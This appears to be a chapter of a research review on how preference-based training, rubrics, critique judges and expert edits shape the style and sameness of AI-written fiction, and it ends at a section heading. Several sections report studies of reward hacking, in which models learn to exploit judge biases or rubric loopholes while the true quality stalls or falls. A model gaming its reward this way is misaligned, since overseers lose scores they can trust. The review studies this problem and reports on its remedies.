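An editor could use a judge that picks the better of two stories 70% of the time, because the editor can overrule it. During training, the algorithm applies the judge's preferences to every text the language model writes, and nobody overrules them. A preference that looks slight in a table of results can therefore end up determining almost everything about how the model writes.

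### Reward minus a penalty

Developers usually train the language model to maximise

average reward − β × divergence from the original model

The divergence is the average of ln(new probability / original probability) over the texts that the trained model writes. It is 0 if training has changed nothing. The developer chooses β (beta), which sets how much reward the model must gain to justify moving away from its starting point. The best possible solution has a simple form:

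new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

Three of the five readers preferred the strange story, which gave it a reward 0.41 higher than the careful one. If the original model was equally likely to write either, the formula gives these shares:

| Beta | Strange story | Careful story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

At a beta of 1, the model writes the strange story as often as readers preferred it, because the exponential undoes the logarithm that turned their votes into a reward. At 0.1, the model almost always writes the story that a small majority preferred. Two readers in five preferred the careful story, but the model writes it only about once in 59 tries.

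The reward model learned the readers' preferences correctly, and the training did what the developer asked. The average reward is highest when the model always produces the highest-scoring text, so only the penalty favours a mixture. Raters can't correct this because someone comparing two stories has no way to mark the winner down for resembling earlier winners.

The formula describes the model that training would produce if it ran to completion, but developers often stop sooner. Beta values are also hard to compare between projects, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta.

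A small experiment in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) shows the effect of the penalty. The researchers trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences, and deducted reward for length. Many of the sentences were correct with or without an optional "that". When beta was 0, any deduction for length made the model drop the word more than 98% of the time. This follows from the formula, since without a penalty all the probability goes to the highest-scoring output, however small its lead. With a beta of 0.04, the shift was more gradual.

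In the runs with no penalty and no deduction for length, the reward favoured neither form, yet the model used the short one anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the run. So a model can settle on one way of writing by accident.

The penalty also discourages some changes more than others. *Optimization Is Not All You Need* (Hua and Raley, 2026), an essay by a researcher at Scale AI and a literary scholar, points out that the penalty is small when a model stops writing what it seldom wrote, but large when it starts writing what it never wrote. If the original model writes a certain kind of story 1% of the time, dropping it altogether creates a divergence of only about 0.01. Raising another kind from a probability of one in a billion to 1% creates a divergence of about 0.15. Hua and Raley conclude that training excludes from the start whatever the original model never wrote. That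 is slightly too strong, because language models give almost every text some probability, and at a beta of 0.1, a lead of about 2 points in reward multiplies a text's probability by a billion. But the training algorithm can only reward texts that the model writes during training, and the model may never write one that improbable.

### When the score rises and the writing gets worse

This section has so far assumed that the reward is accurate. Overoptimisation happens when a model is trained so heavily on an imperfect score that the score rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

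Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that a little training against a reward model produced summaries of Reddit posts that people liked better. With much more training, the reward model predicted further gains, but people liked the summaries less and less.

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the pattern. Human raters would have cost too much, so a large reward model played the part of the true judge. Smaller reward models learned from its verdicts, and the researchers then optimised texts against the smaller ones. Let d be the square root of the divergence from the original model. When they simply generated many answers and kept the top scorer, the true score followed

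true score = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. With a at 1 and b at 0.1, for example, the true score climbs until d is 5 and is back where it started when d is 10, although the smaller model's score keeps rising. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with a logarithm in it. Larger reward models and more comparisons postponed the decline. The penalty, somewhat disappointingly, did little that stopping early wouldn't have done.

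These models were small by today's standards, and the constants are now only of historical interest. The method is harder to apply to fiction, because Gao and colleagues could plot the true score only by treating one model's scores as the truth. Someone training a model to write novels would need new readers at every stage, and those readers would disagree.

The blogger nostalgebraist has conjectured that naively optimising fiction for "literary quality" yields one ornate style, a form of overoptimisation. A plausible mechanism is that metaphors and odd pairings of words are easy to detect and mark a text as having literary ambitions, whereas restraint looks much like having nothing to say. The model judges that favoured Heilig's nonsense would push a writer towards this style, as would DeepSeek R1's middling marks for plain news writing. But these judging tendencies don't prove what caused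 the style. Comparing two training runs that differed only in their reward would provide much better evidence.

### How alike the texts are

Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tasks to 22 models from seven corporate families. According to Hua and Raley, the models' answers scored as well as people's when judged one at a time, but were far more similar to one another. The researchers then told the models to be imaginative and bold, and offered a $200 cash prize for the highest score. Individual answers became more creative, but the range of answers across the models did not change, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have called this an improvement.

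"Artificial Hivemind", by Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025), found the same thing with questions that people had really asked chatbots. In one case, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and most of the 1,250 answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. Many people would also think of a river first, so this example alone proves little. Wenger and Kenett's comparison with human answers is stronger evidence.

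*Generative AI mode collapse*, on Gwern's website, attributes the loss of variety to learning from preferences and mentions models that refuse to write poetry that doesn't rhyme. The Porter and Machery imitations fit this description, since nearly all were in four-line stanzas.

Raters may contribute through a liking for the familiar. Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this "typicality bias". They looked at pairs of answers that raters had found equally correct, and raters tended to think the one that a language model found more probable was also more helpful. Suppose the reward consists of merit plus a bonus of α × ln(original probability). Putting this into the solution above gives

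new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(merit / β)

so the bias raises every original probability to a power greater than 1, which favours whatever was already common. Take two phrasings of equal merit that the original model used 60% and 40% of the time. With α at 0.5 and beta at 0.1 the power is 6, and the split becomes 92 to 8. Neither phrasing is better, and the raters need only have a slight preference for what they have seen before.

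### Predictable to the model, hard for the reader

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) measured how predictable single sentences are, using stories from *The New Yorker* and from workshops for skilled writers. At each point in a story, 28 open models each wrote the next sentence from the text so far. Each model then scored how surprising its own sentence and the author's were, and the author's was two to four times as surprising.

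Part of that gap comes from the method, because a model measures surprise with the same probabilities it uses to write its own sentence. Sui therefore relies more on a second measure, which is how much the preceding story raises the probability of a sentence. The models' sentences followed more closely from what came before in every case, and the difference was about a quarter larger for creative writing than for essays or news.

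Sui reports that training after the first stage widens the gap. This is true of most of the models on raw surprise, but the results on the second measure are mixed. For the *New Yorker* stories, the gap grew in seven of the eleven models that Sui tested both before and after this training, shrank in three and stayed the same in one. The gap already existed in models that had seen no ratings, with human authors a little more than twice as surprising as those models.

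Sui also suspects that the penalty makes outputs more predictable, because it keeps models close to safe, common ones. In the two-story example, the penalty has the opposite effect, because a larger beta preserves more of the original mixture. But if the original mixture is already too predictable, the penalty can't make it less predictable.

Clark and colleagues found that recent models use rare word sequences more often than people do. They collected chats, coding sessions and essays from 14 models and looked for features that psycholinguists know slow readers down. All nine of the newest models often describe things as acting like people ("this asymmetry bites") and often use unusual pairs of words. Most also string nouns together and, in conversation, leave out the "that" in phrases like "the house the builders left".

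To check whether the subject matter forced these choices, Clark and colleagues had software translate each sentence into Japanese and back. The difficult features became rarer, so a plainer wording had usually been available. Translation tends to make any writer's prose plainer, but the text of some older and smaller models changed much less, which suggests that the newer models' style partly explains the drop.

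Sui tests whether a model can predict its own prose, while Clark and colleagues test whether its word sequences occur in human writing. A model that habitually uses phrases people don't use could predict its own prose well, even though those phrases would be missing from human writing. One Claude model, for example, used the phrase "verified red" four times in a single coding conversation. Few English speakers would have predicted that phrase, but the model evidently gave it a high probability. The two findings may also differ partly because the studies used different genres and models.

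*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) found that when models rewrote passages by people, the words in the new versions were more predictable in context, and also longer and less common. The new versions were shorter and took slightly less time to read overall, but readers spent longer on each word. Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, also reports simple, consistent patterns in models' word sequences.

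Clark and colleagues don't think human ratings caused the difficult prose, because raters tend to reward longer answers and this style is compressed. They suspect training on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a checker rewards the right answer regardless of how readable the response is. Their experiment with the optional "that" shows that pressure for brevity can spread, since the model also began dropping the word after "sure", which had not appeared in its training. The experiment doesn't show that companies applied such pressure, but in the Olmo family of models, the effects grew from the original model to the one trained to follow instructions, and again to the one trained to reason.

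### Error or invention

Hua and Raley make a more basic objection than the one about sameness. They argue that a procedure can measure how improbable a sentence is but can't determine whether the improbability is an error or an invention. A false legal citation and a new image are both unlikely continuations, and the difference between them arises only when somebody interprets them. So a system that manages improbability will suppress both.

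Their example comes from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. Given the opening of a mock news report about a herd of English-speaking unicorns, it continued the report and gave the animals four horns. When Hua and Raley gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same opening, it replied that unicorns are mythological. The example is weak because the opening reads like news and nobody asked for a story. A model that corrects a news report but writes about unicorns on request can tell error from invention, if only from context, though they say it can't. They would answer that a model writing whimsy on request is just completing a task, whereas nobody had asked GPT-2 for the four horns. Losing that unrequested invention is a real loss, but it is different from being unable to tell error from invention.

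The argument holds up well as a description of improbability, and Sui's figures support it. Sui scored the quality of passages with a reward model that Chakrabarty and colleagues had trained on experts' preferences. Sui concludes that uncertainty "strongly correlates" with quality, but the average correlations are between .07 and .11 in size. Even a correlation of .11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation, so a developer can learn almost nothing about whether a passage is good from how surprising it is.

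A reward model learns from the judgments of readers, who have already interpreted the texts. If readers reliably prefer inventive writing to mistakes, the model can learn whatever in the wording separates the two. It doesn't measure improbability, because the formula for fitting it to readers' judgments has no term for how likely a sentence was. The best reward model on *LitBench* agreed with Reddit's voters on 78% of pairs of stories, so it had learned something about what those readers valued.

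However, the evidence from single words and from nonsense favours Hua and Raley. DeepSeek R1 hardly lowered its score when Moëll replaced Morrison's words with more common ones, and OpenAI's models gave Heilig's gibberish high marks. Saying that models cannot make this distinction would be too strong, but the models tested so far seem to make it badly. Researchers could test this further by pairing strange sentences from admired authors with equally improbable mistakes and seeing whether a reward model trained on good readers' judgments can tell them apart.

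Readers may also disagree. Three readers thought the strange story was inventive, and two thought it was a failure. A reward of 0.41 records which opinion won and by how much, but even a better reward model couldn't settle a question that the readers hadn't. Hua and Raley observe that people could at least argue with critics and schoolmasters, and that much of literary history consists of successful appeals, in which usage once condemned as barbarous became accepted style. A developer can make a similar kind of appeal by collecting new ratings and training again, but its success depends on enough raters having changed their minds. In the meantime, training makes the disputed style rarer, which gives raters fewer chances to reconsider it.

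### The Unslop contest

In 2026 the company Hyperstition offered $10,000 for the best story written entirely by AI. Entrants were in effect competing to get models to write outside their usual style. Horst's *Machining Friction* quotes the organisers' invitation to entrants who survived the early cuts. The organisers wanted stories of under 10,000 words with no human editing, and were interested in elaborate systems for generating them.

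Hua and Raley report that it failed. Entrants gave their models lists of habits to avoid and had them generate, rate and select drafts, and the stories converged on a "clean, restrained, workshop register". Readers on the forum The Motte also saw convergence, but on nearly the opposite style. One complained of purple prose with a metaphor in almost every sentence, and quoted an entry that compares a taste to "the underside of a clean plate", to stale water and to a dry stamp. Only the complaint fits nostalgebraist's conjecture. The winning story could support either description. Its second paragraph has a ribbon "the color of dried blood", and its third is a single plain sentence about lying down in the dark to eat the day.

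The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* gave a first impression that the work was neither slop nor especially good, and noted that ChatGPT rated it very highly. It also quotes Gwern, who thought the best entries could be worth rereading after careful editing. Gwern was more struck that many of the stories, which included urban horror, martial arts comedy and fairy tales, seemed to be hidden allegories about AI. In *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, a Hacker News discussion started by the user networked, one reader of "The Tallyman" could find no such allegory in it. Gwern replied that its debt collector has a clerk's voice and is bound by rules that it seems to regret. Almost any story about rules and servants can be read as an allegory about AI, so the allegories are weaker evidence of sameness than the prose is.

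The contest is also a poor experiment. The organisers bought entrants a subscription to Claude unless they asked for something else, so the stories may resemble one another because one model wrote many of them. The entries that people discuss are those the judges liked, so they also reflect the judges' tastes. People still influenced the stories despite the ban on editing. One entrant on The Motte had gone through dozens of versions of a system, supplied it with a large body of their own writing, and thought this made the difference.

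Horst suggests that the fault in AI fiction is that its sentences could be swapped for others without loss. A well-known story by an OpenAI model includes the line "I am nothing if not a democracy of ghosts". Horst asked ChatGPT for alternatives and got "a congress of whispers", "a republic of voices" and nine more, and any of them would have worked. This is a good test, but the same phrase can fail it in one work and pass it in another. "A democracy of ghosts" comes from Nabokov's *Pnin*, where it describes what a lonely exile dimly believes in, and nothing could replace it there. A reward model given only the phrase would have to score both uses alike.

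### Other causes of the sameness

Some of the predictability comes from the text that models learn from first, the most obvious alternative explanation to ratings, since Sui found a gap even in models without later training. Later training also matters, but its effect varies between models. Authors were about twice as surprising as Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model both before and after later training, while for the smallest of Google's Gemma models the ratio rose from 2.2 to 3.9. If this training unavoidably caused narrowing, the companies' models should have narrowed by more similar amounts. Larger size may also limit the narrowing, since the larger models in three families changed less. All the models Sui tested are far smaller than the ones most people use.

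Companies also choose a style on purpose. Hua and Raley argue that business customers are paying for predictability, and they reproduce instructions, apparently extracted from Google's Gemini, for the model to mirror the user's tone and humour. A chatbot that answered tax questions in difficult literary prose would be a bad product, even if its raters admired such prose. Companies can apparently change their models' prose if they want to. Clark and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5.5 with Opus 5 on 21 measurements of difficult features, and the newer model did better on 19. They don't know what Anthropic changed.

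Or perhaps the prose is acceptable and readers are tired of it. A reader may enjoy a neat triplet the first time but not after a year of seeing one every day. This would explain why people who seldom read poetry liked ChatGPT's imitations, while heavy users of chatbots complain about a single word. It would also make the style keep changing. A commenter on Hacker News observed that "delve" has nearly vanished from AI writing and that everything is now "quiet", and wondered whether people had stopped liking "delve". If so, tired raters mark down one mannerism, training removes it, and the next one to score well spreads until they tire of that too.

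Showing the same passages to heavy users and to people who have hardly used a chatbot would reveal how much of the dislike comes from exposure. It could not explain why the models' answers are so similar, because readers tire of a habit only after it recurs. Wenger and Kenett, who did not measure readers' boredom, also found that the answers were similar to one another.

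## Rubrics, written critiques and expert edits

A reader who gives the strange story a 1 could also list the requirements it fails, explain the score in a paragraph, or rewrite its faulty sentences. Developers collect these rubrics, critiques and edits, and each records much more of the reader's judgement than a score does. But reinforcement learning needs one number per text, so the developer eventually has to convert them into a number.

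### Adding up a rubric

To train with a rubric, a developer writes a list of criteria and gives each a weight. A model judge then marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0). In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the text meets:

reward = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of weights

Suppose a rubric for short stories has four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Strange story | Careful story |
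|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising premise | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Distinctive voice | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Events follow from one another | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Clear sentences | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 5/10 | 5/10 |

The marks show that the stories have opposite strengths, but the training algorithm receives only the two totals. Many of these algorithms have the model write several stories for one prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If these two stories were the whole group, their totals would be tied and the model would learn nothing from them. If the developer raised the weight for voice from 2 to 3, the strange story would score 6/11 against 5/11 and training would favour strangeness.

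*Literary Axioms* (Liu, 2026) proposes five dimensions for evaluating literature, including coherence and distinctiveness. Liu declines to combine them into one score because a work may deliberately violate any of them. A critic can leave the dimensions separate, but someone training a model has to combine them somehow.

Some requirements don't need weighing. Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *RLMR*, a project at the Chinese company Tencent, give the example of a slogan that must begin with X and have no more than 15 words. Their writing reward model scored one slogan 8.9 and another 9.0, but the second had 16 words and began with "eXperience". They therefore added a second model that checks whether a text follows every instruction. If it breaks one, they subtract enough from its score to put it below the group's average:

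penalty = (n × best score among rule-breakers + n × margin − sum of all scores) / number of texts that obey

Here n is the number of texts in the group. Suppose three texts score 8, 8 and 3, the second breaks an instruction, and the margin is 1. The penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. The second text's score drops to 4, which is 1 below the new average of 5, so training discourages it.

When Liao and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the writing reward alone, its score on a writing benchmark rose from 6.14 to 7.05, but it followed instructions less often and its answers grew much longer. Averaging the two rewards raised the score to 7.13. Using the penalty raised it to 7.93, and the model followed instructions better than with either of the other methods. Human raters judged responses to 200 prompts and preferred the penalty method to the writing reward alone in 45.5% of cases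 and to the average in 33.5%, with ties counted separately. The abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which matches neither figure.

An automatic penalty suits a word limit, which the user has set and anyone can check. It would do harm if applied to a criterion like "the ending resolves the plot", because a story that failed it would lose no matter how good the rest was.

### Adding one criterion at a time

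In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, researchers at Oxford and Microsoft used a fixed rubric to train a small model to write fiction. The judge's scores rose almost to the maximum, but the stories didn't consistently win more comparisons with the untrained model's stories.

The researchers then made two changes. First, a frozen copy of the original model compared the stories in each group of eight in pairs, on a single criterion. A story's reward was the share of these comparisons it won. Second, they added a new criterion every 100 training steps. The newest criterion got half of the total weight and the older ones split the rest equally, so with five criteria each older one counted for 12.5%.

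They chose 100 steps after training models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then fell. Adding a criterion at that point changes the target before the model overfits to the old one.

Three professional raters each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Training on a score tends to make texts more alike, but the trained model kept 93% of its original entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. A model trained on the fixed rubric kept 73%.

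Comparing seems to have helped more than the growing rubric. On one benchmark, where GPT-5.2 was the judge, these were the win rates against the original model:

| | Fixed rubric | Growing rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Judge scores each story | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Judge compares stories | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Win rates on a second benchmark showed the same pattern, although the growing rubric did much better by Elo rating on that benchmark. The human raters never compared stories from the two kinds of rubric, so the evidence for the growing rubric comes only from model judges.

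### When the parts and the whole disagree

The education researcher D. Royce Sadler raised a more general objection to rubrics in 2009. When teachers mark work criterion by criterion, the total sometimes contradicts their judgement of the whole. They may find one essay brilliant although it doesn't excel on every criterion, and another dull although it does well on all of them. Adding more criteria doesn't solve the problem, because teachers often notice that a quality matters only when they meet a work that has it or lacks it. If Sibley is right that no list of features guarantees an aesthetic verdict, we should expect such contradictions however many criteria a rubric includes.

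In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 59.2% of comparisons but scored them slightly lower on a rubric, at 40.0 against 40.8.

The clearest evidence comes from medicine. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a rubric and a strong judge to train a model to answer medical questions. Three leading models then compared its answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the original on 78.4% when they judged each answer as a whole. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

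The weights explain much of this. About 90% of the total weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it can go wrong, and the same is surely true of stories. A developer could repair this rubric by adding a criterion for conciseness, but Sadler argues that the developer would discover the next omission only after the model had exploited it.

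A defender of rubrics can reply that people can contest a written criterion. A novelist whose story lost marks for an unresolved ending can say that the ending is meant to be unresolved, whereas a score of 0.5 alone gives the novelist nothing to argue with. Mahmoud and colleagues' own diagnosis supports this reply, since they could add up the weights only because the rubric stated them. A whole-work judgement might have avoided the fault, but nobody could have found a similar fault by reading such a judgement.

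### How models exploit rubric judges

A model can also exploit the judge that applies the rubric. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They gave a judge known biases by adding a bonus to its score whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, and they also recorded the score without the bonus. In six of eight settings, the model in training learned to earn the bonus, and its reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell.

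The model learned to exploit a bonus for a feature sooner when that feature had tended to appear in good answers early in training. The tasks were following instructions and answering health questions, but the result is worrying for fiction. Striking metaphors often appear in good writing, so if a judge overrates them, a model trained on its scores should learn to exploit that bias early.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted before training which of a judge's flaws a model would exploit first. For each kind of worthless answer, they multiplied how often the model already produced it by how often the judge accepted it. The kind with the highest product was the first the model exploited in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred. The judges checked answers to mathematics problems, and the researchers had first trained the models to produce the worthless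 answers occasionally. If the rule also holds for stories, a judge that overrates ornate prose is most dangerous when training a model that already writes it, and developers could measure both tendencies in advance.

Better judges help. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that a model had newly learned to satisfy during medical training. The share of these criteria that three stronger models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% under a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% under a strong one. Overall quality still fell under the strong judge, because a judge can't penalise a fault that the rubric omits.

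Other remedies change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* hides a different random selection of criteria at each training step. *Rubric Curriculum RL* reports a rise in win rate from 57.5% to 65.7% after dropping criteria from its fixed rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in a rubric and repairs them before training.

### Training a judge to write critiques

Unlike a rubric's marks, a critique can explain why a text succeeds or fails. Developers can train a judge to write critiques, as Li and colleagues at Alibaba did with their generative reward model.

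1. The judge first learned to imitate the analyses by Gemini 2.5 Pro that had reached the screenwriters' verdicts. After this stage, the largest version agreed with screenwriters on 63.1% of the test pairs.
2. It then wrote several analyses of each new pair and got +1 for every one that ended in the recorded verdict and −1 for every one that didn't. The pairs included those on which Gemini had failed. Li and colleagues gave extra weight to confident mistakes and hesitant successes, and less to confident successes. Agreement rose to 68.3%, compared with 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.
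3. To train the storytelling model, they had it write a group of stories and picked one at random as a reference. The judge compared each of the others with it, and a story got +1 if it won and −1 if it lost.

The last step reduces an analysis of pacing, character and originality to a plus or a minus. A story that barely beats the reference gets the same reward as one that is far better, and if the reference is the best of the group, the second-best story gets the same −1 as the worst.

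Even so, the model trained with the better judge wrote better stories. People preferred them 62.7% of the time to stories from a model trained the same way with a conventional reward model.

It isn't clear how much of the judge's training data came from people. According to the main text, the data included the screenwriters' verdicts, while an appendix describes the training preferences as machine annotations. Screenwriters judged the test pairs and wrote detailed reasons for their choices. But Li and colleagues report only how often the judge's verdicts matched the screenwriters', so the judge may have reached some of the 68% that matched for the wrong reasons.

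### Right verdicts, wrong reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, found that this is common. They split human raters' written reasons, mostly from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, into separate points and counted how many a model's reasons covered. In one example, a user wanted short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. The rater's four points included that the losing answer exceeded the limit and never named the product. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the winning answer, but o3 gave three of the rater's points and o3-mini gave none. o3-mini instead cited the winner's emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters", which doesn't prove that the answer met the limit.

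Unlike the models in Haverals and Martin's study, o3 and o3-mini had to list their reasons before choosing, which evidently doesn't guarantee good reasons.

Training a judge on verdicts made its reasons worse. On 207 pairs of creative texts, the share of points made by humans that the judge also covered fell from 24% to 17%. The share of its reasons that praised one text without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the reward depends only on the verdict, training does not reward checking the details if a superficial cue gives the same answer.

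Wang and colleagues then multiplied the reward for the verdict by a score for how well the judge's reasons matched the human ones. Coverage on the creative texts recovered to 25%, only slightly above where it started. But a writing model trained with this judge scored 69.1% on a creative-writing test, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only judge. Rewarding the reasons alone failed because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted them.

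Matching human reasons is a reasonable test for a limit of 100 characters but a more doubtful one for literature. Two critics can admire a story for different and equally good reasons, and a judge that noticed a real fault nobody else had mentioned would get no credit. The researchers also discarded 143 of their 350 creative examples because raters disagreed about them. This method, too, turns the reasons into a number.

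### Turning edits into training pairs

An edit records which words a professional would change. For *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty and colleagues used 1,282 paragraphs written by language models, each 150 to 400 words long. Professional writers had marked and rewritten weak passages, such as clichés and needless explanations, making about eight edits per paragraph. Each paragraph also had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing.

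Chakrabarty and colleagues treated the edited version in each pair as the better one. They showed every pair in both orders, so the 1,000 paragraphs reserved for training yielded 2,000 comparisons. They trained a small reward model on these comparisons and the 2,000 quality scores. The two versions of a paragraph share a subject and most of their words, so the reward model has fewer irrelevant differences to learn from than it would with two separate stories.

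This method assumes that editing improves a text. An editor who disliked the strange story might remove what its three admirers loved, and the tamer version would still be labeled as better. Edits also omit the editor's reasons. For some versions of the reward model, Chakrabarty and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the reasons, guided by examples from two professional writers.

They tested the reward model on 4,729 judgements from five datasets.

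| Dataset | Texts compared | Judges | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI | Experts | 1,120 | 99.8% |
| Art or Artifice | Human and AI, or both AI | Experts | 144 | 80.6% |
| LAMP | Human and AI, or both AI | Experts | 1,206 | 72.6% |
| Style Mimic | Both human | Experts | 300 | 67.3% |
| LM Arena | Both AI | General public | 1,959 | 51.0% |

The overall accuracy of 74.3% is an average of the five rows. Counting every pair equally would lower it to about 70%. A commercial AI detector got 100% on Synthetic Mirror without training in literary quality, so success there may only show that the reward model recognises machine prose. The Style Mimic result is better evidence because people wrote all of those texts. On LM Arena, the reward model did no better than chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the public's judgements there may be noisy, but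 the public may also want something different from what the editors wanted.

They also trained language models on the edits themselves, to find and replace weak phrases, and tested whether the reward model could pick good revisions. For each of 100 drafts, a model produced 20 revisions, and nine professional writers ranked the original, a random revision and the revision with the highest reward. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, with 1 as the best. The writers agreed with the reward model 66% of the time overall, but only 55% when two versions scored within half a point of each other, and 80% when the gap was above three points. Large differences in this reward therefore predict writers' preferences much better than small ones.

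For a later version, the team added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors and scored each one 10. They gave 7.5 to each of 80 paragraphs that writing students had published in literary magazines. No one rated these paragraphs individually, so the scores reflect the writers' standing. The retrained model then gave original excerpts by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9. Passages that language models wrote from short prompts about the same content got medians between 4.8 and 6.6. Language models may well be that far behind, but these scores can't establish it, because the reward model was trained to give award-winning authors a 10.

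### Cost, information and exploitation

| | Human work | Information before the final number | Likely exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Write the criteria once | Which criteria a text meets | Add whatever earns marks and neglect the rest |
| Critique | Explain a verdict on each pair | Reasons, including unexpected ones | Appeal to superficial cues behind the judge's verdicts |
| Edit | Rewrite each text | The exact words that an expert would change | Avoid the marked faults without having anything to say |

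Rubrics need the least human work, but judging with them can take a lot of computation. Comparing every pair among eight stories takes 28 comparisons per criterion, so a rubric with 13 criteria needs 364 per prompt. Experts cost far more per judgement. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their writers $10 to rank three short texts, and rewriting a paragraph takes longer than ranking it against others.

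Critiques can hold the most information about a whole story. An editor can repair a cliché by changing a few phrases, but can't easily show in the same way that a novel's plot is dull. Edits have the advantage that a language model can learn from them directly. The models that revised drafts trained on the editors' replacements, and numerical scores were used only when the reward model chose among the resulting revisions.

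None of these projects compared all three methods on the same texts, so it is unclear which is hardest to exploit. The rubric judges were used for hundreds of steps of training, while the edit-based reward was used only to choose among 20 revisions, which gives a model much less opportunity to find its flaws. Fresh edits would probably be the best defence, because professionals who regularly edited the model's writing during training could mark a new mannerism when it first appeared, whereas the author of a rubric would have had to anticipate it.

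## Reward models that represent disagreement

A pluralistic reward model represents readers' judgements of each text as several numbers, or a spread of them, rather than one. This distinguishes a story that three readers love and two hate from one that everybody mildly likes. The developer must then decide what the language model should do about the disagreement.

### Four rules for five readers

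Suppose the five readers' scores measure how satisfied they are with each story. Three love the strange story and two hate it. A developer who knows all five scores could still follow any of four rules.

| Rule | What the model writes | Satisfaction of the three | Satisfaction of the two | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Strange story for everyone | 5 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Best for the worse-off group | Careful story for everyone | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
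| Match the population | Strange story 60% of the time | 4.2 | 1.8 | 3.24 |
| Serve each reader separately | Whichever story the reader prefers | 5 | 3 | 4.2 |

Maximising the average favours the strange story, even though two readers hate it. Protecting the worse-off group gives everyone a story that nobody loves. Matching the population preserves variety but often gives a reader the wrong story. Serving readers separately gives each group the story it prefers, but the model has to know who is asking, and the rule doesn't help a prize jury or a publisher that must choose one text for everybody.

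There are many possible rules between the first two. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a family of averages with a setting, α, for how much inequality matters:

welfare = (mean of score^(1 − α))^(1 / (1 − α))

When α is 0, the formula gives the ordinary mean, and as α grows the result approaches the lowest score. At 0.5 the strange story gets 3.03 and still scores slightly higher than the careful one. The order reverses at about 0.54. The developer can't determine the right α from the readers' scores. The formula also assumes that one reader's 5 represents as much satisfaction as another's, and Sorensen and colleagues accept that this may be false.

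### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues also distinguish three ways a model can be pluralistic. An Overton pluralistic model, named after the Overton window, the range of politically acceptable views, presents every reasonable answer. If a user asked whether to forgive a brother, it would explain the case for forgiving him and the case for keeping away. This suits advice and criticism, since an essay can set out two readings of *Hamlet*, but a single story can't be both the strange one and the careful one. Someone also has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a bad decision produces false balance.

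A steerable model adopts a particular perspective on request. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalisation as a form of steering towards a single user's perspective. Steering can lead to stereotyping. For example, a model asked to write for "literary readers" might give them all the same mannered prose.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would, which is the 60:40 rule. Sorensen and colleagues think this may help in creative work but not in customer support, where a company wants consistent answers. Someone has to choose the target population, and the model reproduces that population's common opinions even when they are harmful.

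Ordinary training seems to reduce this third kind of pluralism. On survey questions, the distance between the answers of Google's Gemma 7B and those of Americans rose from 0.36 to 0.52 after alignment training (0 is a perfect match). The distance also rose for nearly all the other models that Sorensen and colleagues tested. These were early models answering multiple-choice questions, but the later "Artificial Hivemind" study found sameness in open-ended answers, which also suggests a loss of pluralism.

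More recent work trains models directly for variety. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to summarise their answers.

### Hidden groups and the Borda count

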